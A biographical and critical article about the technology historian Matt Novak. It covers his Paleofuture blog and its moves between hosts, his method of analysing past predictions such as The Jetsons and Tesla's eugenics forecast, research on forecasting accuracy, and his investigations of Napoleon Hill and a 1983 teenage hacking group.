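# Matt Novak: Paleofuture, Gizmodo and the history of technology promises

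## Novak's career from 2007 to 2026

Matt Novak is an American writer on the history of technology, known mainly for Paleofuture, a blog about how people in the past imagined the future. He started it as a student in 2007 and kept the name through every change of host. *Smithsonian* magazine hosted the blog from 2011, and the technology site Gizmodo hosted it from 2013. In January 2023, Novak turned it into an independent site with a paid tier. He was writing for Gizmodo again by March 2024.

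The blog covers futurism, which here means any attempt to picture or predict the future, in a forecast, advertisement, comic strip, film or exhibition. Retrofuturism is an interest in the futures that earlier generations imagined, such as the jetpacks and flying cars of the mid-twentieth century. When Novak introduced Paleofuture to Gizmodo's readers in 2013, he argued that these past visions of the future give an unusually honest view of a generation's hopes and fears.

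Curators were exploring past visions of the future more than twenty years before Novak's blog existed, although some of his press coverage gives the impression that he invented the pursuit. *Back to the future*, Simon Usborne's 2012 profile of Novak for the British newspaper The Independent, presents him as the founder of a discipline called paleofuturism and, as far as Novak knew, its only expert. The profile also describes *Yesterday's Tomorrows*, the book Novak calls the bible of retrofuturism. It accompanied a 1984 Smithsonian exhibition that included a 1937 Buck Rogers ray gun and a jetpack. Novak turned the interest into a regular publication and, after almost five years, into a living.

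### A class assignment, 2007 to 2011

In a July 2012 interview with Laura June for *5 Minutes on The Verge*, Novak traced the blog to childhood visits to Epcot, the Disney park in Florida that opened in 1982 with the future as one of its themes. Even when he went with his family in the early 1990s, he thought he was looking at a 1980s version of the future. He told June that theme parks are so expensive to build that it is very hard to keep a futuristic one fresh for even a decade.

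Novak started Paleofuture in 2007 for a writing class that required every student to start a blog. He took the class in what turned out to be his last semester of college. Other students wrote about themselves, but Novak did not think he was interesting enough for that. He wavered between writing about old comedy records and past visions of the future.

Usborne places the class at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. Novak never graduated. Adam Crymble, who profiled him in January 2010 for the history website Active History, reported that he had left three credits short of a journalism degree and had no formal training as a historian. Crymble also gives a slightly different origin for the idea, a childhood trip to Disney's Tomorrowland. The two versions are easy to reconcile because Disney's Florida resort has both Tomorrowland and Epcot, but Novak's own account to June is the better authority.

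For almost five years Novak ran Paleofuture as a hobby alongside a day job. Usborne writes that he had "a previous life as an advertising executive" and bought old postcards, cartoons and newspaper clippings on business trips, adding them to what he found on eBay. No other account mentions advertising. Crymble had earlier called him simply a writer based in St. Paul, Minnesota, though both descriptions could be true of a man with a salaried job and a blog.

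The site was then called Paleo-Future and already had the address paleofuture.com. Novak began by publishing two posts a day, but had given up that pace by 2010. A typical post reproduced an old source and added a short comment. He told Crymble that his most loyal readers were academics, who often emailed to ask whether they could use the material in their classes. Crymble held the blog up as a model for historians who wanted an audience online. Novak attributed its success to usually having things that people could not find elsewhere on the internet. To get them, he bought material on paper and scanned it, and his purchases filled much of the apartment he later had in Los Angeles. According to Usborne, discovering *Yesterday's Tomorrows* led Novak to spend more time on the blog.

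### Smithsonian and the freelance years, 2011 to 2013

The blog's first move began in late 2011, when *Smithsonian*, the magazine of the American museum group, approached Novak and offered to host it. He accepted and quit his day job. He also now had editors. In *The Paleofuture Blog Has Moved to Gizmodo*, his farewell post there in May 2013, he thanked two of them, the digital editor Brian Wolly and the senior editor Mark Strauss, for making his work "immeasurably better". During this period he also worked on the project that brought Usborne to him, a long series for the fiftieth anniversary of the cartoon *The Jetsons*.

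Novak also wrote for other outlets while he was at *Smithsonian*. By mid-2012 he was a regular writer for BBC Future, the BBC's science and technology features site, the American magazine Pacific Standard, and The Daily, a newspaper made for tablet computers. He had also written a feature for The Verge on how people had once imagined the future of television. At Pacific Standard he had a second blog, Time Machines, with a slightly different subject from Paleofuture's. Pacific Standard lists columns by him on a plan to deliver mail by rocket, on an "electric directory" of 1917 that he compared to Google Maps, and on long-playing records, which were used for audiobooks for blind listeners before they were used for music. The rocket mail column would have suited Paleofuture, but the other two are about machines that existed, and Novak used them to show that familiar products had forerunners.

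The sources disagree mainly on whether *Smithsonian* employed Novak or paid him as a freelancer. In October 2012, Usborne wrote that the magazine now employed him full-time. Seven months later, in his first post for Gizmodo, Novak thanked the sites he had written for over "my past two years as a freelancer", listing *Smithsonian* first.

Novak's version is the more likely one. He was describing his own working life, and a full-time employee of one magazine would not ordinarily have been blogging for two others. He also recalled in 2023 that part of the appeal of Gizmodo's offer was the chance to write full-time for a single publication, which would have been no novelty to someone who already did so. Usborne's phrase may come from a misunderstanding. In that same first Gizmodo post Novak said that Paleofuture had become his full-time job "a couple of years ago", and a reporter who heard something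 similar could easily have taken it to mean a staff post. Some doubt remains, because in 2023 Novak also spoke of writing the blog for *Smithsonian* "while writing freelance articles on the side", as if the blog and the freelance work were separate arrangements. A standing contract for the blog, with freelance fees from everyone else, would fit everything except Usborne's "full-time". (The "two years" is itself a rounding: from late 2011 to May 2013 is about a year and a half.)

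### Gizmodo, 2013 to 2023

In 2013 Joel Johnson, the editor-in-chief of Gizmodo, emailed Novak to ask whether he would be interested in writing for the site. Gizmodo, founded in 2002, then belonged to Gawker Media, a New York network of blogs. Novak recalled ten years later, in his farewell post on Gizmodo, that the offer "felt like winning the lottery" because it meant a full-time job at one publication, with the freedom to write bluntly on any topic.

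He started at Gizmodo in May 2013. He promised *Smithsonian*'s readers that Paleofuture would be the same blog with the same sole author, and said the main difference would be that he would stop writing for Pacific Standard and BBC Future. He no longer mentioned The Daily. He told Gizmodo's readers that most of his posts would still draw on his own collection, which by then included comic strips, animation cels, press photographs, toy ray guns, Space Age lunchboxes and handwritten letters from futurists such as the designer Buckminster Fuller. Because the blog relied on one writer and material he owned, it could move with him, which helps explain how it changed hosts so often and stayed recognisably the same.

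In early 2014, Novak announced in Gizmodo's *The Paleofuture Blog Is 7 Years Old Today* that every Paleofuture post, including those from the original site and *Smithsonian*, was now available at a Gizmodo address. The blog was turning seven, so it must have begun in early 2007.

Paleofuture kept its own identity within Gizmodo. Bunk, a website that collects writing on American history, has an author page, *Matt Novak*, that lists five of his articles from May 2018 to February 2020 and credits them all to Paleofuture rather than Gizmodo. Meanwhile, Novak's work for the site had expanded well beyond old predictions to cover politics and technology companies. Univision bought Gizmodo in 2016 after Gawker's bankruptcy, and the private equity firm Great Hill Partners bought it in 2019 and ran it as part of a group called G/O Media. When Novak left, his view was that Gizmodo had kept the same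 ethos under its different owners.

His job ended in two steps, so accounts of when he left can differ by a month and a calendar year. Mariam Ahmed (2022), in *Gizmodo senior writer Novak laid off*, reported the redundancy on 15 December 2022 for Talking Biz News, a business journalism trade site. Novak was then working from Australia, and in a tweet quoted by Ahmed he said Australian labour law allowed him to keep writing for about another month. He published a farewell post in January 2023, during his last week. In it, he mentioned ten years at Gizmodo, though counting from May 2013 it was about nine years and eight months. "Senior writer", in Ahmed's report, is the only job title on record for him at the site. Neither Ahmed nor Novak gave a reason for the redundancy.

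### The independent site, from January 2023

In his December 2022 tweet, Novak wrote that he did not know what he would do next, that he would probably return to the United States, and that he would welcome offers of writing work. In his farewell post about a month later, he directed readers to Paleofuture.com, which held an archive of all his Paleofuture articles since 2007, and to Paleofuture+, a paid subscription he had just launched. Subscribers got members-only articles, rare futuristic films, and access to a private Discord chat server where they could discuss past visions of the future.

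The archive returned to its original address, and readers paid for the blog directly for the first time. The price and the number of subscribers are unknown, so it is impossible to judge whether Paleofuture+ could have supported Novak by itself.

The blog directory ooh.directory counted 60 posts on Novak's independent site between June 2023 and April 2024. There were nine each in June and July, eight in August and six in September, then four or five a month from October to March. The count stops in April with a single post, probably because the directory last read the site's feed early that month. Novak was publishing about twice a week in the summer of 2023 and about once a week from the autumn, far less often than the two posts a day of 2007.

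According to the directory, gaps may come from errors in fetching the feed, so a low month could be due to a technical fault rather than Novak writing less. But six similar months in a row look more like a real change of pace than a series of faults. The three latest posts, including an obituary of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, are listed at 223 to 249 words each. They may be short, or the feed may have carried only the opening of articles that continued for paying members.

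Novak also ran a newsletter on Substack. Reletter's *Paleofuture Substack*, an entry in a newsletter database, lists it as weekly, with free and paid tiers and 17 issues. A weekly newsletter would reach that number in four months, so Novak either kept it up for a short time or sent it irregularly. The recent issues have headings such as "New articles from Paleofuture" and seem to have been meant mainly to bring readers to the site. The entry dates the latest issue to "a year ago" but is itself undated. Novak had clearly stopped sending the newsletter weekly by the time of the entry, and it is uncertain whether he has sent any issues since.

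Forbes is the least documented of Novak's employers or clients. He has written for the magazine, but the dates and terms of that work are not established. He could have been a staff member, a paid outside contributor or an occasional freelancer. His Substack biography lists only Gizmodo as a former outlet.

### Back at Gizmodo, from 2024

The earliest sign of Novak's return to Gizmodo is an article of 15 March 2024 about a social network that the United States government had secretly built to destabilise Cuba. Bunk's author page for Novak lists the article with Gizmodo as the publisher. Bunk includes only articles that interest its editors, so Novak may well have returned earlier. He returned before G/O Media sold Gizmodo to the Swiss company Keleops in June 2024, so G/O Media owned the site both when he lost his job and when he came back.

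Novak kept Paleofuture open when he returned to Gizmodo. In March 2024, the month of the Cuba article, the independent site carried five new posts, as many as in any month since September. Its pace had slowed about five months before the first known article from his return, so the return does not explain the slowdown unless he was already writing for Gizmodo in the autumn of 2023.

The arrangement was still in place on 25 August 2026, the date of the latest confirmed piece, *Elon Musk* (Novak, 2026), which covers the Tesla chief executive's promises for a humanoid robot. The byline gives Novak's name but no job title. He refers to Gizmodo's earlier coverage of Musk as something "we" had written, as a staff writer would, though a regular freelancer might do the same. It remains unclear whether he returned as an employee or regained the title of senior writer. The article links to his X account,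 which is still called @paleofuture.

According to his Substack biography, Novak is writing a book about the films that American presidents watched at the White House. The biography lists Gizmodo among his previous jobs, so he must have written it between January 2023 and his return to Gizmodo, and it is not evidence that he is still working on the book in 2026. He was still writing about film and government in early 2024, when he published a post on Hollywood movies that American politicians of the 1950s did not want foreigners to see. No title, publisher or publication date for the book has been found.

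## How Paleofuture reads old predictions

Novak's articles on old predictions tend to follow the same steps. He finds a prediction in a physical source, such as a comic strip, advertisement, magazine or press photograph, and dates it. He asks who made it and for whom, compares it with what happened, and then asks what hope or fear produced it. Writing on Gizmodo in early 2014, he said he enjoyed deciding whether an old prediction was right, but he called accuracy "really just a jumping off point" and found it more interesting to ask why someone had made the prediction and what people were excited or terrified about at the time.

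### From the source to the hope or fear

Most of the sources come from Novak's own paper collection. In UWM's *Future shock* (2012), a profile from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, he names as his favourite *Closer Than We Think!*, a newspaper strip that the commercial artist Arthur Radebaugh drew from 1958 to 1962. (The profile also places Novak's old day job at a Minneapolis marketing firm, which is probably what Usborne meant by advertising.)

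Knowing when a prediction was made lets Novak relate it to the events of its time. In LAist's *Apocalypse then*, for example, he linked the apocalyptic predictions of the 1970s to hard economic times and said societies tend to be more pessimistic when the economy is down.

A prediction's intended audience helps explain its content. In *Past Predictions*, a 2012 Q&A for the PBS science series NOVA, Novak tied twentieth-century futurism to the rise of consumer culture. Companies used pictures of the future to sell goods to a growing middle class, so the best-known pictures are of machines. Predictions that challenged social or political norms reached fewer people because nobody used them to sell anything.

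Comparing a prediction with what happened is most useful when it exposes an assumption. *Futurist Friday* (2011), from the American museum association AAM, recommended Paleofuture to museum staff as practice in spotting assumptions. Its example was a 1958 picture of postmen with jetpacks, which Novak had set beside a 1959 prediction that came close to email. In that prediction, messages were beamed through space but then printed out for delivery, because its author assumed that mail was a physical object.

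Novak considers more than whether old predictions came true. In Education Futures' *Matt Novak takes us on a Paleofuture look* (2013), he traced the meal pill, a complete dinner in one tablet, to feminist novels of the late nineteenth century, whose writers wanted to free women from the drudgery of the kitchen. The prediction failed, but a reader who checked only its accuracy would miss the complaint about housework behind it.

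The method is weakest when it generalises from one picture to a whole generation. Novak believes that old visions of the future honestly reveal a generation's hopes and fears, but in the same 2013 interview he said his work had taught him to be sceptical of attempts to classify an entire generation. A Radebaugh strip is good evidence of what one artist thought newspaper readers would enjoy, but much weaker evidence of what Americans in general hoped for.

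Novak's remedy is to look for other kinds of evidence. He pointed to polls in which approval of funding for the Apollo Moon programme mostly stayed between 35 and 45 per cent and peaked at 53 per cent, around the first landing, although many Americans remember the 1960s as a time of united support for the programme. His explanation for the false memory is that the people now telling the story were children then. This is plausible, but the polls provide no evidence for or against it.

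### The Jetsons

Novak applied the method at length in his *Smithsonian* series on *The Jetsons*, an animated comedy about a family living in 2062. The American network ABC first showed it on 23 September 1962 and dropped it after one season of 24 episodes. For the fiftieth anniversary, Novak wrote an introductory essay, *50 Years of the Jetsons* (2012), and then recapped every episode. In the essay, he called the show the single most important piece of twentieth-century futurism but argued that virtually nothing in it was new. The show's makers had condensed the jetpacks, flying cars and robot maids of the day into 25-minute episodes for children, and reruns then fixed these ideas in American minds.

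There is good evidence that *The Jetsons* invented almost nothing. Novak cites Danny Graydon, author of the official guide to the series, who found that the show's artists drew on futurist books of the time. In a later recap, Novak set stills from the show beside French pictures of an automated barber, tailor and floor scrubber in the year 2000. He leaned towards the writer Isaac Asimov's date of 1899 for the pictures, but warned that accounts of their origin conflict and that he could not vouch for Asimov's. MeTV's *A futuristic 1956 industrial cartoon is incredibly similar to one Jetsons episode* describes an even closer forerunner, the Automobile Manufacturers Association's film *Your Safety First*. The film features a futuristic father with a son and a daughter, and the father's voice actor, George O'Hanlon, voiced George Jetson six years later.

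American children watched reruns of the same 24 episodes of *The Jetsons* on Saturday mornings for two decades, until the studio made new ones in the mid-1980s. Novak argues that this repetition made viewers see a possible future as a promised one, and left adults feeling betrayed when they had no jetpack. As evidence, he cites how often people mention the show. Within a few days in 2012, he collected examples from fashion, film, music and a car show.

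These examples show that "the Jetsons" is common shorthand for the future, but not that the cartoon created the expectation. If its gadgets were already everywhere, as Novak argues, the same children also saw them in comics and advertisements.

Novak thinks ABC dropped *The Jetsons* because the show suffered more than its rivals from being seen in black and white. Fewer than 3 per cent of American households had a colour television in 1962, and only viewers of five ABC-owned stations could be sure of a colour broadcast. His explanation is interesting, but it is a guess. He gives no ratings for those five stations, and with so few colour sets in use, they might not have settled the question.

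Novak's main criticism of *The Jetsons* is that its makers imagined new machines but kept society the same. In *His Boy Elroy*, a BackStory radio segment, he pointed out that the show has no people of colour and that Jane, the mother, has no job outside the home. He made a similar point about class in Smithsonian magazine's *The Jetsons and the Future of the Middle Class*, his recap of an episode in which a billionaire takes the family to court for custody of their dog. Novak called the show conservative, meaning attached to the status quo in everything except technology. He allowed that its makers had a practical reason for this, since viewers in 1962 needed a family they could relate to.

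In the essay, Novak asked how American expectations might have changed if George had taken a monorail or a flying bus instead of a flying car, and said the question was impossible to settle. He raised it again with Usborne, asking whether a cartoon with mass transit would have affected public policy, since so many leaders had grown up on the reruns. He added that he was "probably a fool to ask". Novak gives no example of an official or a decision that the show influenced, so any effect on policy remains conjecture.

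### George Jetson's job

The recap of the tenth episode, "Uniblab", which ABC broadcast on 25 November 1962, shows how Novak handled one subject, automation. His recap in Smithsonian magazine, *The Episode Where George Jetson Rages Against the Machine*, starts with two minor gadgets. One is a videophone, which Jane uses to call the doctor when her son, Elroy, feels ill. Novak traces the idea to the February 1925 issue of *Science and Invention*, in which the publisher Hugo Gernsback predicted that doctors fifty years later would be too busy to visit patients and would diagnose them by radio. He then compares it with 2012 plans to move some British health service consultations to Skype.

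The daughter, Judy, has an encyclopedia in the form of a tiny "micro-book". Novak writes that microfilm had led people to expect everything to get smaller, and that few imagined an encyclopedia like Wikipedia, with no physical form. As with the printing of the beamed letter, the mistake was to assume that text would still have to exist on paper or film.

In the main plot, a robot called Uniblab becomes George's rival at work. It coaxes George into criticising his boss, Mr Spacely, and records him. Someone then spikes the robot's oil, it malfunctions in front of Spacely's investors, hiccuping like a drunk, and George's job is safe again. Novak pairs this plot with an article from the 4 January 1959 issue of *Parade*, a mainstream American magazine, headlined "Will Robots Make People Obsolete?" Its author predicted that only a privileged few would have the right to work, that delinquents would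 vandalise robots, and that the inventors of new parlour games would be heroes.

Novak concludes that the episode is arguably the darkest of the series because it told children that a machine might one day replace them. The *Parade* article supports his view that fear of automation was as mainstream as hope for leisure. He has no evidence of how children understood the episode, so the message to them is his own interpretation.

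Novak returned to the subject in *Automating Hard or Hardly Automating?*, a Smithsonian magazine article on the nineteenth episode, in which George complains of having worked two full hours in a day. (In BackStory, Novak gives George's hours as three a day, three days a week.) The joke rested on a serious expectation. Novak writes that automation was supposed to cut the average working week to 30 or even 20 hours by 2000. On the radio, he mentioned government studies that assumed a short week, but he didn't name any.

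The expectation of shorter working hours had some basis, according to Swinburne University's *What The Jetsons got right, and very wrong, about the future* (2023). Workers had won a 40-hour week by the 1950s, and optimists assumed that such gains would continue in the second half of the century. The gains did not continue, and the "leisure society" never arrived.

### Tesla's prediction for 2100

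Paleofuture also covers darker predictions. *Nikola Tesla the Eugenicist*, which Novak published in Smithsonian magazine on 16 November 2012, includes a passage he transcribed from the 9 February 1935 issue of the American magazine *Liberty*. In it Tesla, the Serbian-American electrical inventor, predicted that eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, would be "universally established" by 2100. Tesla noted that several European countries and American states already sterilised criminals and the mentally ill, but he called this insufficient and wrote that no one who was "not a desirable parent" should be allowed to have children.

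The passage came from an article called "A Machine To End War", according to Gizmodo's *Despite his own mental illness, Nikola Tesla advocated eugenics*. Three days after Novak's find, Knapp (2012) credited him with uncovering the evidence in the Forbes article *Tesla, Eugenics And Rationalizing Dehumanization*.

Nobody can yet check Tesla's prediction for 2100, but Novak did not need to. Tesla took laws and opinions of 1935 that he approved of and extended them by 165 years, so the passage reveals something about 1935 whether or not the prediction comes true. Novak aimed the article at admirers who treated Tesla as a saint, including Matthew Inman, whose online comic called him the greatest geek who ever lived. He wanted to remind them to be careful when "making gods of men", and the transcription is enough to make that point. His claim that Tesla's own mental illnesses would probably have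 put him among the "undesirable" is weaker, because he gives no evidence for the diagnosis.

The work that made Tesla famous dates from the 1880s, and Novak had a separate quarrel with the admirers about that.

### Many builders, few artists

Inman had credited Tesla with inventing alternating current, the form of electricity that supplies homes. Novak answered in Pacific Standard's *Nikola Tesla and the Myth of the Lone Inventor*, based on a 2013 talk of his, that Galileo Ferraris had developed a similar system in Italy at about the same time, and that Charles Bradley, Friedrich Haselwander and others had also worked on the technology. He did not deny that Tesla's contribution was important, but he objected to the idea that one person invented the whole system.

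Talent did not always determine which inventors succeeded. Mental Floss' *The Myth of the Lone Inventor* reported that Novak said in the talk that people in Russia and France had ideas for an early computer network in the mid-1960s but lacked the institutional backing that Americans had. He also argued that the lone-inventor story suits people who want to owe nothing to the society that created them. The overlapping inventions are good evidence against the story, but his claim about who benefits from it is a political judgement that he did little to support.

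Novak had already used the same reasoning in his 2012 interview with June to explain why prediction fails. He said that one person or a small group usually draws a vision of the future, while it takes an entire society to build the real one. Even the builders do not know how it will look when they finish. For example, a fashion for pleated plastic shorts in 2020 might be enough to make an artist's drawing of the car of 2020 look ridiculous.

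This argument counts against his own speculation about *The Jetsons*. If it takes a whole society to build the future, putting George on a monorail would probably have changed very little. The argument also explains the failure of detailed pictures of the future better than the failure of narrow forecasts, because the choices of millions of people can be easier to predict in total than one by one. For example, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, an error of roughly 4 per cent.

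### Testing the claims about prediction

Novak told June that no one has ever been "correct" about the future, because something is always a little off. This is true almost by definition of a picture of a whole world, because it contains so many details. But a forecast that answers one yes-or-no question can be correct. The population forecast falls in between, because it was strictly speaking wrong but close enough to be useful.

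He also said that people have not improved at prediction, and that those of 1900 predicted 1930 about as well as those of 1970 predicted 2000. The best evidence that people can improve comes from forecasting tournaments, in which researchers collect probabilities for future events and score them afterwards. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analysed two years of forecasts on 199 political outcomes. It used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. On the paper's scale, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

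The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. For the second year, the researchers put the first year's 60 best performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". In the first week of a question, these teams averaged 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. They did not slip back towards the average, as they should have if their first-year success had been luck. It is unclear how much of their lead came from working together, because no equally good group worked alone.

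So prediction is partly a skill, and people can learn it. But the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, while Novak was talking about thirty years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) came closer to Novak's timescale. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead, on which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change.

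Specialists on nuclear weapons were more accurate than other forecasters, averaging 0.034 against 0.057 on a version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better. On borders, specialists had no advantage. Over time, errors there grew about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. The samples were very small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose things that change slowly. Still, some people knew something useful about a date 25 years away, which is more than Novak's account would suggest.

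Results on technology support Novak more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 short-range questions from a 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters. The forecasters underestimated progress in AI and greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Novak had told June that "more of the same" was the future people expect least often. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, so its success supports him only modestly.

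None of these studies compares the forecasters of 1900 with those of 1970, and probably no one could. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score and seldom include probabilities. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Novak's more careful statement to PBS, that he saw no real evidence of improvement over a century, is therefore fair, but his claim that the two generations were about equally good goes further than the evidence.

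His collection can't settle the question either, because it is not a representative sample. As he told PBS, a future that is five per cent cleaner or quieter does not sell books, so the predictions printed in comics and advertisements tend to be spectacular.

Forecasting tournaments also leave out what interests Novak most about prediction, which is what people think to ask. Someone has to write a question before anyone can put a probability on the answer. A forecaster in 1958 could have given sensible odds on postmen using jetpacks without ever wondering whether letters would still be on paper.

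## Historical investigations and debunking

In his articles on Tesla, Novak had already turned from old predictions to checking a popular story about the past, and much of his other work does the same. A short example from his *Pacific Standard* years is "Were There Robot Librarians in the 1950s?" The answer, according to the summary in the magazine's list of his columns, is no. On Paleofuture, Novak would normally ask why someone had imagined a robot librarian, but here he asked whether one had existed. The two questions are related because a drawing or publicity stunt can be mistaken for a working machine once its caption is lost.

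From 2014 he also wrote much longer investigations. Longform, a site that recommended magazine-length journalism, lists four of them. Of the first two, one is about a man who fought the Synanon cult in California and found a rattlesnake in his mailbox, and the other is about the racist foundations of Oregon. The last two, both from 2016, are about a group of teenage hackers and the self-help author Napoleon Hill. The Hill article is the longest of the four, and Longform estimates that it takes 80 minutes to read. Later subjects in Bunk's list include an inventor who could not get a patent because he was enslaved.

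### Napoleon Hill and Andrew Carnegie

Hill (1883–1970) wrote *Think and Grow Rich* (1937), which has reportedly sold more than 15 million copies. Its message is that people who picture wealth firmly enough will get it. Hill said he had learned his principles from the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, then the richest man in the world. By his account, Carnegie met him at his New York mansion in 1908, talked to him for a weekend, and gave him an unpaid twenty-year mission to interview the most successful men in America, with introductions to Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and others. Hill later published a book of his supposed conversations with Carnegie.

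Much of Hill's authority depends on stories like this. Even his official biographers, Michael Ritt and Kirk Landers, wrote that his earlier book *Law of Success* "might well have been discarded as the ravings of a lunatic" if it had not drawn on men such as Edison.

Novak researched Hill on and off for two years and published the result in December 2016. David Nasaw, a biographer of Carnegie, told him that he had "found no evidence of any sort that Carnegie and Hill ever met". When Novak pressed him on whether the book of conversations could have had some basis in real events, Nasaw said only that he had found no evidence that the book was authentic. Novak also reported that Hill started telling the story well after Carnegie's death in 1919. Hill's official biographers concede that the format of the conversations is "somewhat contrived", but insist that the meeting took place.

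Nasaw's answer is the strongest part of this case. A careful biographer could miss one short interview, but a twenty-year commission with letters of introduction ought to have left some trace. Hill's full story is therefore very unlikely, though a brief meeting remains possible. The point about timing is good but less certain, because it depends on what Hill wrote before 1919, and Novak found original copies of Hill's magazines extremely hard to get.

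Novak's weakest argument is that Hill was too busy in 1908, with a divorce, an arrest and a collapsing business. By Novak's chronology, Hill did not go on the run until September, and he could have fitted in a weekend in New York. So Novak's conclusion that "none of it was true" goes slightly further than his evidence. But the burden of proof was on Hill, and he never produced any evidence. According to the official biography, a fire at a Chicago storage building destroyed his letters and signed photographs from famous men.

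Novak found better evidence against another of Hill's claims, that he had sat in President Woodrow Wilson's office in 1918 and advised him on the armistice with Germany. In his own magazine in September 1921, Hill wrote that on the day the war ended he had been "practically penniless" and had sat down at his typewriter to start a magazine. He did not mention Wilson. The passage does not rule out the story, because it covers armistice day rather than the negotiations before it, but Hill made his living from famous connections and is unlikely to have left this one out.

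Hill did meet Edison. Novak traced the only known photograph of Hill with any of his famous businessmen to a December 1923 account in a trade magazine. According to the account, a press agent got Hill into a convention of Edison dealers, where Hill presented Edison with a medal and asked him to pose.

### The fraud allegations

Napoleon Hill's official biography says little about the years from 1903 to 1908. Novak used newspapers and court records to fill the gap, and found a second marriage and a daughter that the biography leaves out. He also found the Acree-Hill Lumber Company of Mobile, Alabama. In 1908 Hill bought between $10,000 and $20,000 worth of timber on credit, sold it for cash at well below the market price, and disappeared. His creditors searched for him, the authorities issued warrants, and postal inspectors investigated him for mail fraud. By December he was in Washington,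 where he dropped his first name, Oliver, and went by Napoleon.

Hill's next venture was the Automobile College of Washington, where students paid for training that consisted of building cars for a manufacturer without wages. In 1912 the magazine *Motor World* exposed the college's later scheme, in which students were to earn commission by selling cars and recruiting others. Hill then opened a school of success in Chicago and sold shares that valued it at $100,000. An Illinois official valued its property at $1,200, and in June 1918 the state issued warrants for Hill's arrest under its law against fraudulent share sales. The following year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged him with publishing false advertising for a Texas oil company in his magazine.

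In 1923 Hill raised about $1,000 in charitable donations in Shelby, Ohio, some of it from schoolchildren, for a correspondence school for prisoners. The prison warden told a local newspaper that none of the money had arrived, and that the chaplain who helped found the school said the same. Hill blamed the chaplain and his associates.

Novak reports no conviction in any of these cases. A court acquitted Hill of altering cheques in 1908, and Novak could not establish how the lumber and Chicago cases ended. The record is persuasive because the accusers had little to do with one another. Timber merchants in several states, a motoring magazine, Illinois officials, a federal agency and a prison warden described similar conduct over fifteen years. The evidence for the 1950s is much thinner. Novak acknowledged having few primary sources for that decade and guessed that Hill had carried on as before.

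### The foundation and Hill's defenders

Novak never saw the private archive of the Napoleon Hill Foundation, which publishes Hill's books and sells courses based on them. In November 2014 he called its chief executive, Don Green, and asked to read Hill's unpublished autobiography. Green refused, saying it contained nothing that wasn't already in the official biography. When Novak asked again by email, Green offered him a day's tour of Hill's home town of Wise, Virginia, in return for a $5,000 donation. Green did offer to send him a published book.

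A private foundation is entitled to keep its papers closed, and the refusal does not show what they contain. But a genuine letter from Carnegie would largely settle the argument in Hill's favour, and the foundation would have good reason to publish it.

The foundation does not seem to have replied directly to Novak's article, and Green has continued to tell the Carnegie story. Green and Whittaker (2021) based *Andrew Carnegie's Mental Dynamite* on Hill's booklets, and the publisher's description presents as fact that Hill met Carnegie in 1908 for a short interview and that Carnegie talked for hours. The magazine *Success* also presents the commission as fact and adds Theodore Roosevelt and John D. Rockefeller to the men Hill met.

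Hill's supporters Ritt and Landers answered the fraud allegations by arguing that he was too trusting, and that dishonest partners stole from the businesses and then accused him. This could explain one or two failures, but it is hard to believe of so many ventures with different partners.

The official biography, *A Lifetime of Riches*, also shows that Hill's reputation already had blemishes before Novak wrote about him. Publishers Weekly's review noted that Hill had spent most of his life going from one get-rich-quick scheme to another, and that the biographers had "put a good spin" on it. One of them, Ritt, was a former executive director of the foundation. Novak added records from outside Hill's circle and checked the famous friendships against them. The review describes Hill as prosperous when he died, whereas Novak wrote that Hill was believed to have had very little money, though exact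 figures were hard to find.

Novak wrote that if Hill's lessons work for some people, "I say good for them", and did not claim that the advice was worthless. He considered Hill's earnings from *Think and Grow Rich* at least partly honest. The journalist Jane Marie interviewed him about Hill for a podcast, and its publisher, Pushkin, promised listeners that they would hear what he had and had not found.

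### Teenage hackers and an informant

In April 2016, Novak published an article in Gizmodo about the Inner Circle, a group of about 15 hackers, almost all of them teenagers. The FBI raided its members in nine states in October 1983. Some people saw them as curious children and others as dangerous intruders. Novak obtained 351 pages of FBI documents and interviewed the group's two leaders to find out what they had done. One, Bill Landreth, was 18 at the time of the raids. The other was 14 and spoke on condition that Novak call him Chris.

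The evidence mostly supports the milder view. Landreth got into Telemail, an email service for large companies, by trying surnames with a capital A as the password. The FBI recorded that the intruders' use of the service in September 1983 cost its operator, GTE, 29 cents on BMW's account and $298 on that of the defence company Raytheon. But Chris deleted Coca-Cola executives' emails, and GTE's customers lost confidence in its security. There was no federal law against hacking, so prosecutors charged Landreth with wire fraud, in effect for three telephone calls he made with his computer. They never charged Chris.

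The FBI's informant was John Maxfield, a 42-year-old who had once hacked telephone systems. He had approached the agency himself, and at first the agents did not know what a modem was. Maxfield later invited young hackers to his Detroit office, and agents photographed them from across the street. At the office, Chris proudly showed Maxfield a list of every computer on the Arpanet, the research and military network that preceded the internet. According to the FBI documents, the network's users had not noticed the intrusion, and the agency learned of it only from Maxfield.

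Maxfield's side is mostly missing from Novak's account. He did not answer Novak's letter, and his last known telephone number was disconnected, so Novak relied on the files, Chris, and a 1990 book whose author had interviewed Maxfield. The FBI had blacked out much of the files, and Novak did not reach any other members of the group.

Novak also credits the Inner Circle with inspiring the first American anti-hacking law, passed in 1984. The FBI asked Congress for such a law in the month of the raids, which fits his claim. But the authorities caught another group, the 414s, at about the same time, and the hacking film *WarGames* had come out in June 1983, so it is hard to say how much influence the Inner Circle had.

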